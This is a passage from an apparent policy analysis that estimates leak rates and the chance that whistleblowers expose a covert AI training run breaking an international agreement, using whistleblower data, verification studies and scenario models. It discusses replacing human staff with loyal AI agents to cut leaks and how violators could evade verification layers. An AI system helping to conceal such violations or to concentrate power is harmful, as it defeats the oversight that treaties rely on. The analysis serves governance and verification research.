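Baker and colleagues think a violator might tell only a small group of people whom it has vetted and keeps under surveillance. Vetting does not reliably prevent leaks. Six of the 30 whistleblower cases come from intelligence, and three of those concern the NSA. The leak rates from PRISM and the NSA's earlier wiretapping program already come from vetted workers who faced severe penalties for disclosure, so lowering them to allow for ordinary vetting would count its effect twice. Lowering them makes sense only if the covert program selects or watches its staff more strictly than the NSA did.

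About three-quarters of the 30 cases happened in the United States, partly because one of the lists comes from an organization based in Washington, and all three of Grimes's scandals were American too. These data therefore can't show how often insiders speak up in an authoritarian state. The leak rate could be far lower in a country without a free press or independent courts, but the government there might also have given its staff more reasons to defect.

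Even in this mostly American sample, between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and about half suffered career damage. Four received death threats, including three employees of private companies. Everyone in the sample spoke out, so it can't be used to estimate how many others such threats silenced. At least 13 of the 30 had worried about retaliation, and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

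Shared guilt should also lower the leak rate. Dentith objected that outsiders and discoverers exposed Grimes's three scandals, and the objection applies in part to this larger sample, in which only 20% to 33% of the whistleblowers were complicit. In a covert training run, nearly everyone who understands the project is helping to break the agreement. If half of the people who knew about the earlier scandals were complicit, but only a quarter of those who spoke up were, then complicit people leaked at half the average rate. A program in which everyone is complicit would then have half the leak rate fitted to those scandals. The true share of complicit people is unknown, and the correction would be larger if it was above one half.

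Compartmentalization reduces leaks mainly by limiting how many people know the secret, so the leak rate per person need not change. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and at least a third were executives. People who know only part of the story either seldom come forward or are not believed when they do.

Replacing staff with AI agents would also reduce the number of people, and it could change which people remain. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that advanced AI could replace them with systems loyal to a single person. Suppose a program has 900 engineers who each leak at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and 100 leaders and trusted technicians who each leak at a tenth of that rate. If AI agents replace all the engineers, the headcount falls tenfold, but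 the combined leak rate falls 91-fold, from 0.273 to 0.003 per year. The chance of exposure in six months drops from 13% to 0.15%.

Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI engineering agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but anyone who ordered or carried out the removal would be another potential whistleblower. The safeguard would work only if developers could reliably control how AI systems behave, and if the violator had not built its own system without the safeguard.

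AI could help protect secrets in other ways. According to *Espionage in Our AI Future*, counterintelligence services could use crime-prediction tools to predict where foreign case officers, who recruit and meet spies, will operate. The article adds that AI may make electronic communications less secure. Both would make it harder for a willing insider to reach a foreign government. But if human sources also become more important, as the article predicts, intelligence services may work harder to find them.

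Many of the reasons to expect more leaks depend on insiders having somewhere safe to report, while a violator can reduce leaks on its own through secrecy, vetting and smaller teams. Without a working agreement that protects informants, a leak rate below the one estimated from the NSA's cleared staff seems more likely than one several times higher.

### What the verification studies conclude

Recent studies of AI verification mostly rate whistleblowing in words. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates it "highly feasible", which means that governments could set up whistleblower programs. The rating is little help in estimating how often the programs would catch a violator. The draft agreement on superintelligence and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also rely on insiders to report violations.

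Baker and colleagues give the most detail and openly acknowledge their uncertainty. They conclude that governments could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each able to verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. These need substantial research before anyone can trust them. The other three, which governments could start sooner, are whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. They do not estimate a probability of detection for these three.

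The phrase "could verify compliance on its own" therefore describes a fully working system and is not a forecast that one of a violator's employees would talk. The three personnel layers also don't give three independent chances of detection, because a team loyal enough to ignore the whistleblower program will probably also lie in interviews and turn away foreign recruiters. If each layer had a 30% chance of success, at least one of three independent layers would succeed 66% of the time, but layers that always succeeded or failed together would succeed only 30% of the time.

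In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is fairly optimistic about verification as a whole and argues that research and policy changes made now would reduce its costs and the security concerns it raises. That is a reason not to treat today's prospects for verification as fixed.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most detailed public attempt to model secret AI projects is in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each tries to make sure the other isn't cheating.

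The project's public descriptions of the model start with chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains that the two governments would first take control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect. The project estimates that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to Alexander, it calculates that a country training AI on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

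The long delay comes from the shortage of computing power. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. It also notes that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

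The estimate of hidden chips leaves out the chance that the project is discovered. In the comments on that post, a reader quotes the supplement's median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents (computing power equal to that many Nvidia H100 chips), and someone apparently on the team replies that this figure is "before accounting for detection". These descriptions give no headcount or leak rate for detection after the chips have disappeared. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors also mentions a model of "black sites", but says it isn't obvious how a contest between a long pause and a covert project would turn out.

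One reader in that discussion puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, in a world where governments have taken AI seriously enough to destroy the factories that make advanced chips. This is a guess, and it doesn't specify a time period. Assuming a constant hazard, a 70% chance within ten years would mean a 6% chance in any six months, while a 70% chance within two years would mean 26%.

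The time a violator needs matters as much as the leak rate. If a covert project really takes ten years to become dangerous, 1,000 people would accumulate 10,000 person-years instead of the 500 in a six-month run:

| Leak rate | Chance of exposure in six months | Chance of exposure in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, three scandals (8.6 × 10⁻⁶) | 0.4% | 8% |
| NSA wiretapping clearances (1.3 × 10⁻⁴) | 6% | 73% |
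| FBI (2.45 × 10⁻⁴) | 11.5% | 91% |

At the two higher rates, insiders would probably expose the slow project but not the fast one. Keeping most chips under supervision therefore makes leaks more useful, because a violator must keep the secret for longer. The calculation again assumes a constant rate.

### What leaks out of AI companies

AI companies have a reputation for keeping secrets badly. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a spy could learn their secrets just by attending a San Francisco party or looking through an office window. He was arguing for much tighter security, so he had good reason to describe the problem vividly. He also predicted that the companies would leak crucial breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

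Baker and colleagues cite press reports from 2024 that leading AI companies had fallen short of commitments to invest in safety and had suppressed whistleblowers. Someone inside the companies presumably helped the reporters. The reported suppression suggests that some employees wanted to speak and that companies could make it risky for them.

Leaks from AI companies are weak evidence about a state-run program. An employee who gossips about a new training method usually isn't accusing anyone of a crime, and may gain status or a better job from it. RAND, a research organization, ranks such algorithmic insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI, so competitors have good reason to hire the people who know them. A state can imprison people for disclosure, cut its staff off from competitors and prevent them from resigning. Many company secrets are also temporary, because the company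 wants to sell the model. Leaking one a few weeks early takes much less courage than revealing a treaty violation.

Friendships among AI researchers help technical gossip spread around San Francisco, but they could also make it harder to formally accuse a colleague. Beri and Baker note that AI researchers form a tight-knit community and expect that reporting colleagues would lose them friends. Social pressure had discouraged at least 14 of the 30 whistleblowers they studied.

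People outside the companies also can't calculate a leak rate for training runs. They can easily count the runs that reached the press before release, but they don't know how many stayed secret or how many people knew about each. A rate based only on the known cases would have the same selection bias as Grimes's set of scandals. If a government quickly recruited company staff for a secret project, their habits would still matter, because the government would have only weeks to change them.

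Chip smuggling is a closer comparison in one respect, because the people involved are knowingly hiding AI hardware from a government. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting cover nearly 300,000 of these. That is about 45% of the smuggled computing power at the median estimate, but the publicly documented share could be under a fifth or close to all.

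A large amount of illegal AI hardware can move without outsiders knowing where it went, even when the public knows that smuggling happens. The 45% is a share of computing power and can't be converted into a leak rate, because one exposed shipment may contain thousands of chips. Prosecutors and journalists also find smugglers by means other than confessions. Smuggling networks depend on commercial middlemen, whom a state would avoid if it already had the chips at home.

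### How a treaty could change the rate

A treaty can change both how often people disclose a secret and how often others believe them. Suppose 1,000 people know about a six-month run, and without any special arrangements one in 1,000 discloses it each year and the other government believes a tenth of the disclosures. A protected channel might triple the number of disclosures, and inspectors who can check them might confirm half:

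| Arrangement | Disclosures per person per year | Share that convince | Leak rate | Chance of exposure in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.001 | 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% |
| Protected channel | 0.003 | 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 14% |
| Inspectors who can check reports | 0.001 | 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 22% |
| Both | 0.003 | 50% | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 53% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how two moderate changes could give a team of 1,000 a 50% chance of exposure. Researchers could not estimate the resulting rate from scandals before the treaty, because the people involved had neither arrangement.

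A treaty can also increase the number of people who know about a violation. An engineer may work on a large training run without realizing that her government has hidden it from the other parties. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees privately read the declarations that concern their own work, while representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. If the declaration were false, the engineer would learn of the violation and would already be in contact with people she could tell.

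Technical monitoring has a similar effect, because a violator who has to defeat it needs more accomplices. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another estimated that Europe has 200 or more. Inspectors could offer most of the leading researchers a way to report that a violator has approached them. An expert who refuses to help may be a better source than one who agrees, since she knows something about the violation and isn't complicit in it.

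All this requires cooperation from the government under suspicion, which could leave the covert team off the list of employees whom inspectors may meet. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publication records and the usual number of staff for such work. They also note that governments could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. These measures don't guarantee that inspectors could meet a team member who officially has a different job.

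Reliable lie detectors would make silence under questioning much more informative. A review of the scenario, *Plan A by AI 2040*, quotes its prediction that agreements will become more stable once anyone who cheats "needs an excuse" for declining to prove otherwise. The AI Futures Project favors accelerating this technology if developers work openly, so that no single government or company can capture it. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because it could be abused. A government could use lie detectors to find disloyal staff before they report anything, which would lower the leak rate.

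Internal channels for raising concerns could also lower a secret project's leak rate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal ways to dissent, protected communication and stronger whistleblower protections for a government-led effort to build AI with general human-level abilities. These could make the project safer by bringing problems to its leaders. But a worried engineer who gets a fair hearing may see no need to go outside, and one who doesn't may still lose months trying to get one. In the 30 cases, many whistleblowers who first raised a problem internally later went outside, but the sample leaves out anyone whose employer quietly fixed the problem.

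An office that receives reports also needs enough people to read them. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics quoted by Beri and Baker say that only 30 to 50 employees read them. That is roughly 500 or more tips per person per year. If a treaty office had a similar workload, a true report about a six-month training run might not be read until the run was over, and the share of disclosures that succeed in time would fall even as the number of tips rose.

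Beri and Baker add that the SEC's program and a similar one for commodity markets started slowly, possibly because few people knew about them. An AI treaty could have the same problem, because its whistleblower office would be least known and least trusted in the first months. During those months, a violator that had hidden chips before the agreement could already be training models.
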